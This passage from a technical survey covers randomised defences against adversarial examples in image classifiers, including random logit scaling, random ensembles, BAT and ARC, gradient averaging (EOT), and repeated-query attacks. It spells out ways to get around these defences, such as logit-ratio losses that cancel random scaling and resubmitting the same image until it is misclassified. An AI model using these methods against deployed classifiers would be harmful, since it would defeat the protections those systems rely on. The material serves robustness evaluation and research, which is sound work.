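A defender can also leave the network unchanged and randomise the last step, which turns its scores into an answer. Some methods change only the scores returned with the label, while others can change the label itself.

### Scaling the logits

Random Logit Scaling (RLS) changes only the scores. Each time the network runs, RLS multiplies all the logits by the same random factor $m$, which it draws uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. If two labels have the softmax probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ without scaling, scaling changes the ratio between them to

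$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\Big(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\Big)^{m}.$$

A ratio above 1 stays above 1 for every positive $m$, so the labels keep their order. For example, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%. These become 62% and 38% with $m=0.5$, and 99.3% and 0.7% with $m=5$, but the first label is always more probable. An uninformed classifier therefore loses no accuracy, and a defender can add RLS to any trained network.

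RLS is meant to defend against attackers who see only the network's scores. Such an attacker tries a small change to the image and keeps it if the true label's lead over the runner-up shrinks. Suppose a change reduces the lead from 1 to 0.9 before scaling. If the network multiplies the scores by $m=2$ for the first query and $m=6$ for the second, the lead seems to grow from 2 to 5.4, and the attacker discards a useful change. With factors between 0.5 and 10, an attacker would wrongly discard a change of this size 44% of the time, which is close to the 50% error rate of guessing.

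*Random Logit Scaling* compares RLS with three defences that add noise to the input, the features or the logits. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where attackers had 10,000 queries per image and a perturbation limit of 12.75/255. NES estimates the gradient from the scores, SignHunter estimates only the gradient's signs, and Square is the random search from AutoAttack. The calibration error measures how far the network's confidence is from its accuracy.

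| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES succeeds | Square succeeds | SignHunter succeeds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Noise on the input | 3.4 points | 88.4% | 79.0% | 60.3% | 4.5% |
| Noise on the features | 0.6 points | 84.9% | 70.9% | 45.1% | 2.7% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.4 points | 87.4% | 66.2% | 43.1% | 2.6% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4% | 59.9% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
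| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0% | 43.1% | 17.9% | 4.5% |

RLS also did well on ImageNet, where the wider range reduced Square's success against a ResNet-50 from 100% to 48.5%.

In a separate test of the wider range, Square succeeded on 44.5% of images with a budget of either 1,000 or 5,000 queries, and on 46.2% with 10,000. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine robustness, since extra queries hardly helped. But RLS never changes a label, so the protected network has exactly the same adversarial examples as the unprotected one, where Square found one for every image. The search stalled, probably because one query with an unusually small $m$ made the lead look tiny and no later query seemed to improve on it.

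### Getting around the scaling

The researchers tried only one adaptive attack on RLS, which sends each image $k$ times and averages the scores. Against the wider range, this raised Square's success rate from 36.3% at $k=1$ to 42.5% at $k=10$ and 73.2% at $k=100$. Successful attacks at $k=100$ took about 2,000 queries on average. The three kinds of noise were weaker defences, with attack success rates of 84% to 85% at $k=100$. A limit of 10,000 queries allows only 100 steps at $k=100$, so an attacker with more queries would probably do better against all of these defences.

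Averaging is an inefficient way to remove a common factor. With factors between 0.5 and 10, the standard deviation of $m$ is 52% of its mean, and averaging 100 queries only reduces this to about 5%. A ratio of logit differences removes the factor completely with one query. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give $(5-3)/(5-1)=0.5$, and multiplying them by 4 gives the same result, $(20-12)/(20-4)=0.5$. Croce and Hein's ratio loss has this form. An attacker who sees the scaled logits, as the paper's threat model allows, could therefore run Square on such a ratio as if RLS were not there.

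If the service returns probabilities instead, the attacker can take logarithms first, because $\log p_i'-\log p_j'=m(z_i-z_j)$. This fails when the computer rounds the smaller probabilities to zero, as often happens when the factor is large. The attacker would then have to repeat the query until a smaller factor came up.

The wider range makes the scores uninformative more than it makes them random. Only about 1% of its draws are below 10, and a typical factor is in the hundreds. The calibration error of 4.5% equals the network's error rate, as it would if its confidence were nearly 100% for every image, right or wrong. The same behaviour would give the VGG-16 network, which has an accuracy of 91.8% in the same tests, a calibration error of about 8%. The researchers warn that this is a problem in medicine and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, where people rely on the confidence as well as the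 label.

The same reasoning applies to any randomness that leaves the decision unchanged. Such randomness needs no training, but it hides only the scores. Attackers don't need the scores if they make adversarial examples on a copy of the network or work from labels alone, although label-only attacks usually take thousands of queries. A white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the true label's lead, because multiplying the lead by $m$ doesn't change the gradient's direction.

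### Choosing a classifier at random

Randomness can stop an adversarial example only if it can change the predicted label. One way to allow this is to store several classifiers and pick one at random for each query.

Suppose two classifiers both label an image correctly. The perturbation $\delta_1$ fools only the first, $\delta_2$ fools only the second, and no permitted perturbation fools both. If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker submits the perturbation that fools it and succeeds every time. If the defender instead chooses between the classifiers by tossing a fair coin after the image arrives, each perturbation succeeds only half the time. A biased coin would be worse, because the attacker would target the more likely classifier.

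Each classifier still receives the kind of image it was trained on, and the mixture's clean accuracy is the average of the two classifiers' clean accuracies. The attacker's one-half chance of success applies only to a single attempt. An attacker who can submit the same image five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) mention this kind of attacker in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* but study the average error, which is also the subject of the other theoretical results below.

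They call the situation in the example a matching penny configuration, after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Let the adversarial risk $R$ be the expected share of images that the classifier gets wrong under the best permitted attack. For a mixture of classifiers, they prove that

$$R(\text{mixture})=\text{average } R \text{ of its members}-\text{average gap}.$$

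The gap for an image is the probability of picking a classifier that some attack can fool, minus the highest success probability of any single attack. In the example, the gap is $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

Suppose the defender picks between two classifiers with equal probability for 100 images:

- on 20 images, one perturbation fools both classifiers;
- on 20, the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both at once;
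- on 10, the attacker can fool only the first;
- on 10, the attacker can fool only the second.

Each classifier alone would get 50 images wrong, while the mixture gets $20+10+5+5=40$ wrong on average. If the first classifier were vulnerable on 20 more images, it would get 70 wrong and the mixture would get 50 wrong, no better than the second alone. A mixture is therefore never worse than the average of its members, but it beats its best member only if the members are about equally robust and have different weaknesses.

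*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a randomly chosen classifier is never at greater risk than the worst classifier in the ensemble. It also constructs a case where averaging the classifiers' scores, the more usual way to combine them, does carry a greater risk. In a simple example with two images, the first classifier gives the right label a lead of +1 on one image and −2 on the other, and the second classifier does the reverse. Each classifier gets one image right, and so does a random choice between them, on average. The averaged lead is −0.5 on both images, so the averaged classifier gets both wrong.

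### Choosing which outputs to add

A defender can also randomise which outputs the final sum includes. Key-based diversified aggregation normally adds the outputs of all its keyed classifiers, but *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* also tests a version in which a random key selects some of them. Over ten runs, accuracy was slightly lower than with a fixed set, and the difference shrank as the sum included more classifiers.

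Taran and colleagues explain that their fixed sets of classifiers always cover all three frequency blocks where the defence flips signs, whereas a random selection may miss some. With nine classifiers, three per block, only 27 of the 84 possible choices of three cover every block. Each classifier still receives images with the sign flips it was trained on, so the loss comes from less varied votes.

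They argue that the attacker has to guess which classifiers will vote. But choosing three of nine gives only 84 combinations, and if one perturbation fools most of the nine, the attacker doesn't have to guess. As in the two-classifier example, the random choice protects an image only if the classifiers have different weaknesses.

### Can a mixture beat every deterministic classifier?

A mixture that beats its own members might still lose to some other deterministic classifier. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue that randomness can always do better. They treat attack and defence as a game with two classes, in which the attacker uses no randomness and knows both the classifier and the distribution of the data. The attacker also pays a price $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each image they alter. (In another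 version, the price depends on the size of the change.)

In this game, the best attack moves images close to the decision boundary across it. The strip they leave then contains only images of the other class, so the defender does best to relabel it. But relabelling moves the boundary, and a different attack becomes best. Therefore, no deterministic classifier and attack are each the best reply to the other.

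Pinot and colleagues propose mixing the original classifier $h_1$ with the relabelled one, $h_2$. They prove that an attacker gains less against this mixture than against $h_1$ alone if the mixture uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$, where $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda) < \alpha < 1$.

The result depends on $\lambda$, the attacker's penalty for altering an image. Adding $h_2$ creates new weaknesses, but an attack that fools only $h_2$ succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$, which is less than $\lambda$, so the penalty outweighs the expected gain. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, so does the permitted share of $h_2$. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the usual white-box attacker, who can alter every image without penalty.

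They also built a practical version, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). It trains one network adversarially, generates adversarial examples against it, and trains a second network on those examples with standard training. BAT then picks one network at random to classify the input, the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 80% accuracy on clean images and 55% under a PGD attack, while a single adversarially trained network had 83% on clean images and 42% under attack. The attack on the mixture followed the gradient of the exact average loss over the two networks, so it had no sampling error.

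Simple arithmetic suggests that this attack was too weak. The attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first is as robust as the single network in the comparison, it gets 42% of the attacked images right. Even if the second gets all of them right, the mixture's accuracy is at most

$$0.8\times42\%+0.2\times100\%=53.6\%,$$

which is below the reported 55%. The C&W results have the same problem at the largest limit they tested. The single network kept 35%, so the mixture should keep at most 48%, but the reported figure is 53%.

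### An attack that targets one classifier at a time

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) explains why an attack can fail even when it uses exact averages. The attacker wants to lower the average accuracy, but PGD raises the average loss, and these two goals can require different perturbations.

Suppose the defence picks one of two classifiers at random with equal probability, and the attacker can change two input values of an image by $a$ and $b$, with $a^2+b^2\le1$. One classifier outputs $0.8-a$ and the other $0.8-b$, and a positive output is correct. Setting $a=1$ and $b=0$ fools the first classifier, so the attack succeeds half the time. Setting both to 0.71 fools neither, because both outputs are still 0.09. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.58 for the first perturbation and 0.65 for the second. An attack that maximises the average loss therefore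 chooses the perturbation that never works, and an evaluator would conclude that the image is safe.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers, PGD on the average loss behaves like PGD on a single auxiliary classifier that may not be in the mixture, so the attack can miss an existing adversarial perturbation. If the classifiers' gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel and leave the attack without a direction to follow. Training methods that make the gradients differ can therefore raise the measured robustness of a mixture without making it more robust.

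Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one that the defender uses most often:

1. Find the direction that fools the current classifier with the smallest change.
2. Add enough of this direction to the perturbation so far to fool that classifier, then rescale the result to the permitted size.
3. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the mixture's average accuracy.

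In the example, ARC starts by moving $a$ to 1, which already fools the mixture half the time. For linear classifiers that all label the original image correctly, ARC always finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them if such a perturbation exists, though not always the best one.

The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT mixtures of two networks on CIFAR-10, using five architectures. Under PGD on the average loss, the mixtures seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network. Under ARC, they were less robust than the single network for all five architectures. This result agrees with the arithmetic above and removes the main experimental support for BAT. It doesn't contradict the theorem by Pinot and colleagues, which assumes the attacker is penalised for each altered image, and it doesn't show that every possible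 mixture is worse than a single network.

### Replacing a random choice with a fixed rule

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two classes and no penalty on the attacker, for any random classifier there is a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is at least as low.

For any random classifier that chooses between two classes, A and B, there is a deterministic classifier whose risk under attack is no higher. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier labels image $x$ as A. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers A whenever $p(x)>t$. If the true label is B, the attacker's best chance against the random classifier is the highest value of $p$ within the permitted distance, say 0.3. The same attack fools the deterministic classifiers with thresholds below 0.3, which are 30% of them. The same reasoning applies to images of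 class A. The average risk over all thresholds therefore equals the risk of the random classifier, so at least one threshold does no worse.

The deterministic classifier that replaces a random choice among networks is a weighted vote with an adjustable threshold. The one that replaces noise on the input is a slightly more general form of randomised smoothing. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* also replaces randomness with a vote, but its argument holds only if each draw is right more than half the time, which is not true in the two-classifier example.

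Suppose two equally common images, one of class A and one of class B, are each in the same situation as the image in that example. The table gives the attacker's chance of success on each image, then the attacker's average gain with no penalty for attacking and with a penalty of 0.6 per attack.

| Rule | Image A | Image B | Gain, free attacks | Gain, attacks cost 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the first classifier | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
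| Choose a classifier at random | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answer A if either classifier does | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

When attacks carry no penalty, the random choice beats each classifier alone, but a fixed rule that combines them does equally well. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that this must be so. When each attack carries a penalty of 0.6, a 50% chance of success doesn't justify an attack, so the attacker gives up against the random choice but still attacks image B under the fixed rule. This is the advantage that Pinot and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers, and the failure of BAT contradicts neither because BAT is only one way of training a mixture.

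The fixed rule may still be hard to use. It is usually not one of the stored classifiers, and training a single network to reproduce it may not work. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that randomness offers no advantage if the defender's set of classifiers already contains every "either" and "both" combination of its members, but a set of networks of limited size may not contain them all. Voting also requires running every network on each image, while a random choice requires running only one. This saving was a large part of the original appeal of random mixtures.

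### More than two classes

The threshold argument doesn't extend to three or more classes, where a random classifier can beat every deterministic one even if the attacker faces no penalty for altering images. Suppose there are three images, of classes A, B and C. An attacker can turn either A or B into the same altered image $u$, either B or C into $v$, and either C or A into $w$. A deterministic classifier protects image A only if it labels both $u$ and $w$ as A, but it then gets $u$ wrong when the original was B and $w$ wrong when the original was C. It can therefore protect at most one of the three images, so the attacker succeeds on at least two thirds of them. A random classifier can split its answer for each altered image evenly between the two possible labels, so the attacker succeeds at most half the time.

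In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) note that most earlier theory covers only two classes. They use graph theory to study problems with more classes and conclude that randomness can play a crucial role in them.

However, the three-image example works only when images of different classes are extremely similar. Under the usual CIFAR-10 limit, an attacker can turn two photographs into the same image only if no pixel value differs between them by more than 16 steps out of 255. Clearly different photographs differ by much more, so an ideal deterministic classifier could protect nearly all of them. For ordinary photographs, a random choice is therefore useful mainly because the defender's networks are far from ideal, and it helps only if those networks fail under different perturbations.

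## Attackers who know the model and average over its randomness

A white-box attacker knows everything about a randomised network except the random numbers it will draw next. They can run a private copy as often as they like, with new draws each time, and work out how the network behaves on average, though they can't predict any single answer. An image that fools the network under most draws will probably fool it under the next one.

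### Averaging the gradient

Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the gradient in each attack step with an average over many draws. Researchers first used it to make adversarial examples that keep working when someone transforms the image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned it against random defences. The attacker tries to raise the average loss over the draws $r$, whose gradient is

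$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(\theta,x,y;r)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y;r)\big]\approx\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y;r_j).$$

The attacker makes $m$ independent draws $r_1,\dots,r_m$, computes a gradient for each, and averages the gradients. PGD then moves every pixel in the direction given by the sign of the average, as usual.

Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages 1 and the random draws add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single draw gives the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1)=54\%$. Averaging $m$ draws divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt m$, so the average has the right sign 84% of the time with 100 draws and 98% of the time with 400.

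An attack can work even if some signs are wrong. If the loss is roughly linear and all pixels matter equally, a step with a fraction $p$ of the signs correct raises the loss $2p-1$ times as much as a step with every sign correct. This ratio is 8% with one draw, 68% with 100 draws and 95% with 400.

Each step takes $m$ times as much computation as before. Athalye and colleagues don't count this as protection, because a defence isn't more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack. The attack also raises the average loss, which is not always the best way to lower the average accuracy, as the two-classifier example showed.

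### The defeat of SAP and of random resizing

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that were said to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, which means they denied the attacker a useful gradient but left the adversarial examples in place. The researchers defeated six of these seven completely and one partially.

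One of the six was Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP), which mostly deletes weakly active units. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten random draws at each attack step and corrected a numerical problem that had made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% when each pixel value could change by at most 0.015 (about 4 levels on the 0-to-255 scale), and to 0% at a limit of 0.031 (about 8 levels). Even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs, accuracy at the larger limit was below 10%.

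Random resizing did no better. Xie and colleagues' own strongest attack used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and left 32.8% of the images correctly classified. An attacker can estimate the average over all 12,528 patterns well enough by drawing a fresh sample at each step, although Xie and colleagues had called an attack on a much larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used this sampling attack to reduce accuracy to 0% at a limit of 0.031. They made the network give every image a label of their choice, in all ten runs.

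Dhillon and Carlini later found that Athalye and colleagues had re-implemented SAP incorrectly, which weakened it, and that the averaging attack does not work on a correct version. Dhillon and Carlini defeated SAP with their own attack, which leaves the pruning out of the gradient calculation.

A likely reason is that the EOT equation assumes the draws don't depend on the image, whereas SAP's do. Take a unit with value $h$ that survives with probability $q$. SAP outputs $h/q$ if the unit survives and 0 if it doesn't, so the average output is $h$ and its gradient with respect to $h$ is 1. Part of that gradient comes from the unit surviving more often as $h$ grows, which a gradient computed for a fixed draw leaves out. If the defender draws as many samples as the layer has units, an attacker who differentiates $h/q$ in each draw and averages the results gets about 0.42 for an average-sized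 unit in a wide layer, and 0.05 for a unit a tenth that size. An attacker who treats the pruning as if it did nothing gets the correct value of 1 for both.

### Many small steps instead of many draws

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether the attacks had needed to average over random draws. They repeated the published attacks with one draw per step and otherwise changed only the number and size of the steps. The table shows the number of gradients computed for each image.

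| Defence | Averaging at each step | One draw per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 50 gradients, 100% success | 50 gradients, 100% success |
| Random cropping | 30,000 gradients, 100% | 1,000 gradients, 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 30,000 gradients, 100% | 200 gradients, 100% |
| SAP | 5,000 gradients, 100% | 500 gradients, 100% |

The SAP row relies on the code from the original attack, so it may share its flaw. The other rows still show that ordinary PGD was enough, and that these defences contained much less useful randomness than their designers believed.

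PGD averages implicitly when each step uses a new draw. In the earlier example, a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Over 400 steps, the pixel moves in the right direction about 32 more times than in the wrong one, with a standard deviation of 20, so it ends up on the correct side about 94% of the time. Averaging 400 gradients before a single step would have moved it the right way 98% of the time.

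This works only if the steps are small compared with the perturbation limit. With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel reaches the edge of its range after four steps, and only the most recent signs affect where it ends up. Gao and colleagues accordingly found that attacks without averaging did best with small steps, and those with averaging did best with larger ones.

Averaging the gradient over several random draws at each step became worthwhile once the noise was heavy. Two attacks on randomised smoothing with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 each computed 1,000 gradients per image. The attack that took 100 steps with ten draws per step produced the attacker's chosen label on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for the attack that took 1,000 steps with one draw per step.

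An attack that keeps the same random draw for all its steps does neither kind of averaging. Dong and Xu tested Random Projection Filters (RPF) with such an attack, and Dhar and colleagues did the same when they compared HyCAS with other random defences. The small change in RPF's accuracy between 20 and 100 steps is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

### How much depends on knowing about the defence

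*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The paper's own defence adds a random number between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ to every pixel, then simplifies the image by smoothing it or reducing the number of colour levels. The defence requires no retraining.

Their grey-box attacker knows the network completely but doesn't know there is a defence. The table gives results on ImageNet, averaged over nine attacks, with $\delta=0.1$ where the defence includes noise. Reducing the colours to 4 bits leaves 16 levels per channel.

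| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 2.8% |
| 4-bit colours | 68.0% | 52.1% |
| Noise, then 4-bit colours | 61.0% | 67.9% |
| Noise alone | 64.0% | 67.8% |

Accuracy on attacked images can exceed clean accuracy here, probably because the network had originally labelled the attacked images correctly. In the third row, nearly all the protection comes from the noise, since noise alone protects equally well and lowers clean accuracy less. On MNIST, however, adding noise to a version with only two grey levels lowered accuracy under attack from 62.7% to 61.0%.

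The white-box attacker defeated all three random defences that Sharad and colleagues tested, though the randomness made the attack take more computation. They measured the network's average confidence in the attacker's chosen label on 100 ImageNet images. Without randomness, it reached 80% in fewer than 20 iterations. With their own defence, reaching even 60% took about 45 iterations at $\delta=0.1$ and 140 at $\delta=0.2$.

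The attacker also had to change the image more. High-confidence examples needed a normalised $\ell_2$ distortion of less than 0.02 without randomness, but more than 0.025 at $\delta=0.1$ and more than 0.035 at $\delta=0.2$. Sharad and colleagues suggest this might be enough protection against an attacker who has little time or can make only very small changes. The extra distortion is the stronger argument, because 140 iterations take very little time on a modern graphics processor.

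### Why preparing the network also helps the attacker

The defences that were easiest to break had little randomness. A defender can add more, but this lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and the network then has to be trained on random draws to recover that accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the protection.

Their argument concerns invariance, meaning that the network gives an image the same label under every draw. Let $F(x;r)$ be the label the network gives image $x$ under draw $r$. If the network is perfectly invariant, then $F(x;r)=F(x;r')$ for any two draws and any image, including images that an attacker has altered. A perturbation that works under one draw then works under all of them, and the attacker can ignore the randomness. The defender wants labels to stay the same across draws for clean images and change for attacked ones, but ordinary training only encourages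 them to stay the same.

They illustrate this with a classifier whose input is a single number. The number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the attacker can move it by 1. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Retraining moves the decision threshold from 0 to 1 to match the noise. In the last row, the defender also takes a majority vote over many draws of the noise.

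| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Still correct under attack, out of those correct before | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as in the third column. By that measure, the noise raises robustness by 11 points, retraining removes almost half of that gain, and voting removes the rest. They prove that, in their setting, robustness always falls as invariance rises.

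The last column, which follows from the same formulas, shows that the share of all inputs that survive the attack is the same in every row. The noise makes the classifier look more robust only because it makes it misclassify some inputs before the attack begins, and those inputs no longer count.

This exact tie depends on the size of the attack. If the attacker can move the number by 2, the classifier gets 15.9% of all inputs right without noise, 28.9% with noise, and 24.0% with noise after retraining. If the attacker can move it by only 0.5, the figures are 69.1%, 60.9% and 63.8%. Noise therefore raises accuracy against an attack that would usually succeed and lowers it against a weaker one. Retraining shrinks both effects, and the vote removes them.

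### The experiments on invariance

Gao and colleagues then tested real networks before and after fine-tuning on randomised images. One of the defences was BaRT, which applies a random selection of image transformations in random order. The full version has 25 transformations and took researchers three years to break. Gao and colleagues used up to six of these transformations on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks that had often failed now succeeded almost every time.

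*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* also gives results for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. The attack tried to force one particular label, using 100 steps, 20 noise draws per step and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | 23.4% | 14.7% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Clean accuracy after | 83.6% | 77.9% | 71.1% | 56.7% |
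| Attack success before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success after | 63.1% | 29.5% | 18.1% | 12.3% |

At every noise level, attacks succeed more often after fine-tuning. But the networks without fine-tuning are a poor baseline. In the last three columns, their accuracy was close to chance, and the noise had probably pushed most images towards a few labels. An attack aiming for a different label would fail against such a network, but that failure would not be evidence of useful protection.

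Among the prepared networks, the attack's success rate fell from 63.1% to 12.3% as the noise increased. Much of that protection came with lower clean accuracy, but not obviously all of it. Raising the noise level from 0.12 to 0.25 lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points and cut the attack's success rate by more than half, so a network can learn to tolerate noise and still be harder to attack.

This can't happen in the one-number example, because the vote restores the undefended classifier. In a deep network, training with noise can also move the decision boundaries away from the images. Invariance removes only the protection that comes from the attacker not knowing the draw. The protection from moving the boundaries doesn't depend on that, so averaging doesn't remove it, and randomised smoothing can guarantee it.

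### From inputs to features and filters

Gao and colleagues studied randomness in the input and say they cannot comment on how well other random defences work. They expect their findings to apply more widely, because ordinary PGD also defeated SAP and another defence inside the network.

The argument about perfect invariance applies equally to noisy feature maps, deleted units and random filters, because it doesn't depend on where the network applies the random draw. The theorem is much narrower, since it covers only a single number, additive noise and an adjustable threshold. Among the feature defences, weight-covariance alignment matches that setting most closely, and averaging many of its outputs also recovers the noise-free network.

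When noise is added deeper inside a network, the ReLUs make the average output over many draws differ from the output of the network without noise. The averaged network may be more or less robust than the one without noise. PixelDP shows that it can be more robust, since its guarantee applies to the averaged scores.

Gao and colleagues recommend that predictions differ between random draws only on attacked images, and RPF comes closest to this. Its training uses different filters for the attack and the update, which directly discourages perturbations that transfer between draws. However, each training attack uses a single draw, so the network is never trained against perturbations optimised over many draws. It is not known how much of RPF's robustness would remain against such an attack.

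### Reading a robustness figure for a random network

RPF's results with a ResNet-18 suggested that AutoAttack was not working properly on it, and its results with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 suggest the same. The WideResNet with RPF keeps 63.71% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 68.71% under AutoAttack, although accuracy should be lower under AutoAttack. With ordinary adversarial training it is lower, at 52.24% compared with 55.06% under PGD. Dong and Xu don't report that AutoAttack failed on RPF, so this remains an inference.

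AutoAttack's design offers a plausible explanation. It runs its attacks one after another and stops working on an image once one of them succeeds, but against a random network that success may be luck. If a perturbation fools the network on 30% of random draws, AutoAttack can record a success even though the network has a 70% chance of labelling the image correctly on the next draw. Croce and Hein's version for random classifiers reduces this problem by averaging gradients and repeating the evaluation. Dong and Xu may have used the standard version.

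Whatever the cause, the lower figure is safer to use, because the best possible attack is at least as successful as any attack already run. RPF's lead over the adversarially trained WideResNet is then at most 11.5 points (63.71% against 52.24%), not the 16.5 points between the two AutoAttack figures. Athalye and colleagues recommend going further and taking the most successful attack for each image.

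Researchers have tested few of these defences with averaged gradients. In the tests by Jeddi and colleagues and by Stalder and colleagues, averaging lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by at most three points, and that of Parametric Noise Injection by less than one. SAP and random resizing, which did not use adversarial training, lost all their accuracy once researchers attacked them properly.

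The small drop for Parametric Noise Injection is hard to interpret. Most of its noise levels end up close to zero, so there may have been little randomness to average away. But switching the noise off lowered a smaller network's accuracy under PGD by more than 14 points. An attack that averages over the noise well should remove much of that benefit, so a longer attack might reduce accuracy further.

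Adv-BNN, which learns a Gaussian distribution for every weight during adversarial training, did less well when re-tested. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, adapted the attack to the random weights and found no strong evidence that the method was more robust than adversarial training without them. No one seems to have published a re-test of RPF or constrained random weights that uses averaged gradients.

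The number of draws matters too. *Stochastic Security* (2020) describes 10 to 30 draws per step as typical, but in the earlier example 30 draws would give the right sign only 71% of the time. The paper recommends treating the average over all draws as the real classifier, and counting an attack as successful only after enough draws to estimate that average accurately.

The scoring rule can change a random network's measured robustness as much as the attack does, so a robustness figure means little without it. Suppose an altered image fools the network in 70% of draws. A test that runs the network once per image will count such images as correct 30% of the time. A test that takes a majority vote over many draws will count them as wrong. If an attack must fool the network in ten draws out of ten to succeed, it has only a 3% chance.

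An evaluator can also fix the random draw, let the attacker use it, and measure how much robustness remains. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) does this for three defences that add noise to the image. Randomised smoothing was equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once it used about five noisy copies per image. A defence that cleans the image with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, performed almost identically with either kind of noise.

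The third was DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. When Lucas and colleagues made it alternate between two fixed patterns, accuracy rose to 83%, and with three it matched the original DiffPure.

They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning and not from the randomness. The result for two patterns also casts doubt on the other 21 points. Two patterns add little unpredictability, and an attacker who knows them can average their gradients exactly. The change from 67% to 83% is probably due more to an attack that handles randomness badly than to a better defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes from its own case studies that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless they have a principled reason for using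 it.

### Submitting the same image again

An attacker can exploit fresh randomness by submitting the same image repeatedly until the network makes a mistake. Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking for something until a parent gives in. The attacker doesn't need to compute any gradients, only to see whether each attempt worked.

If the network labels an image correctly with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a $1-0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts, whereas a deterministic network would give the image the same label every time.

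An evaluator has to measure $p$ separately for each image, because average accuracy doesn't show how much an attacker can gain from repeated attempts. A network with 95% accuracy might classify 95% of images correctly under every draw and the other 5% incorrectly under every draw, in which case repetition gains the attacker nothing. Or it might classify each image correctly in 95% of draws, in which case an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed with every image.

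Lucas and colleagues tested randomised smoothing against repeated attempts by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. Accuracy over repeated attempts fell when each prediction used fresh noise, but stayed level when every prediction used the same noise. With fresh noise, it fell even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies, as in the original method. The images contained no adversarial perturbation, so an attacker who first moved them towards a decision boundary would do considerably better.

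A majority vote helps a great deal when the attack rarely works. If 5% of draws give the wrong label, a majority of 11 draws is wrong about six times in a million, and the probability that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is 0.03%. The vote requires running the network 11 times for every image.

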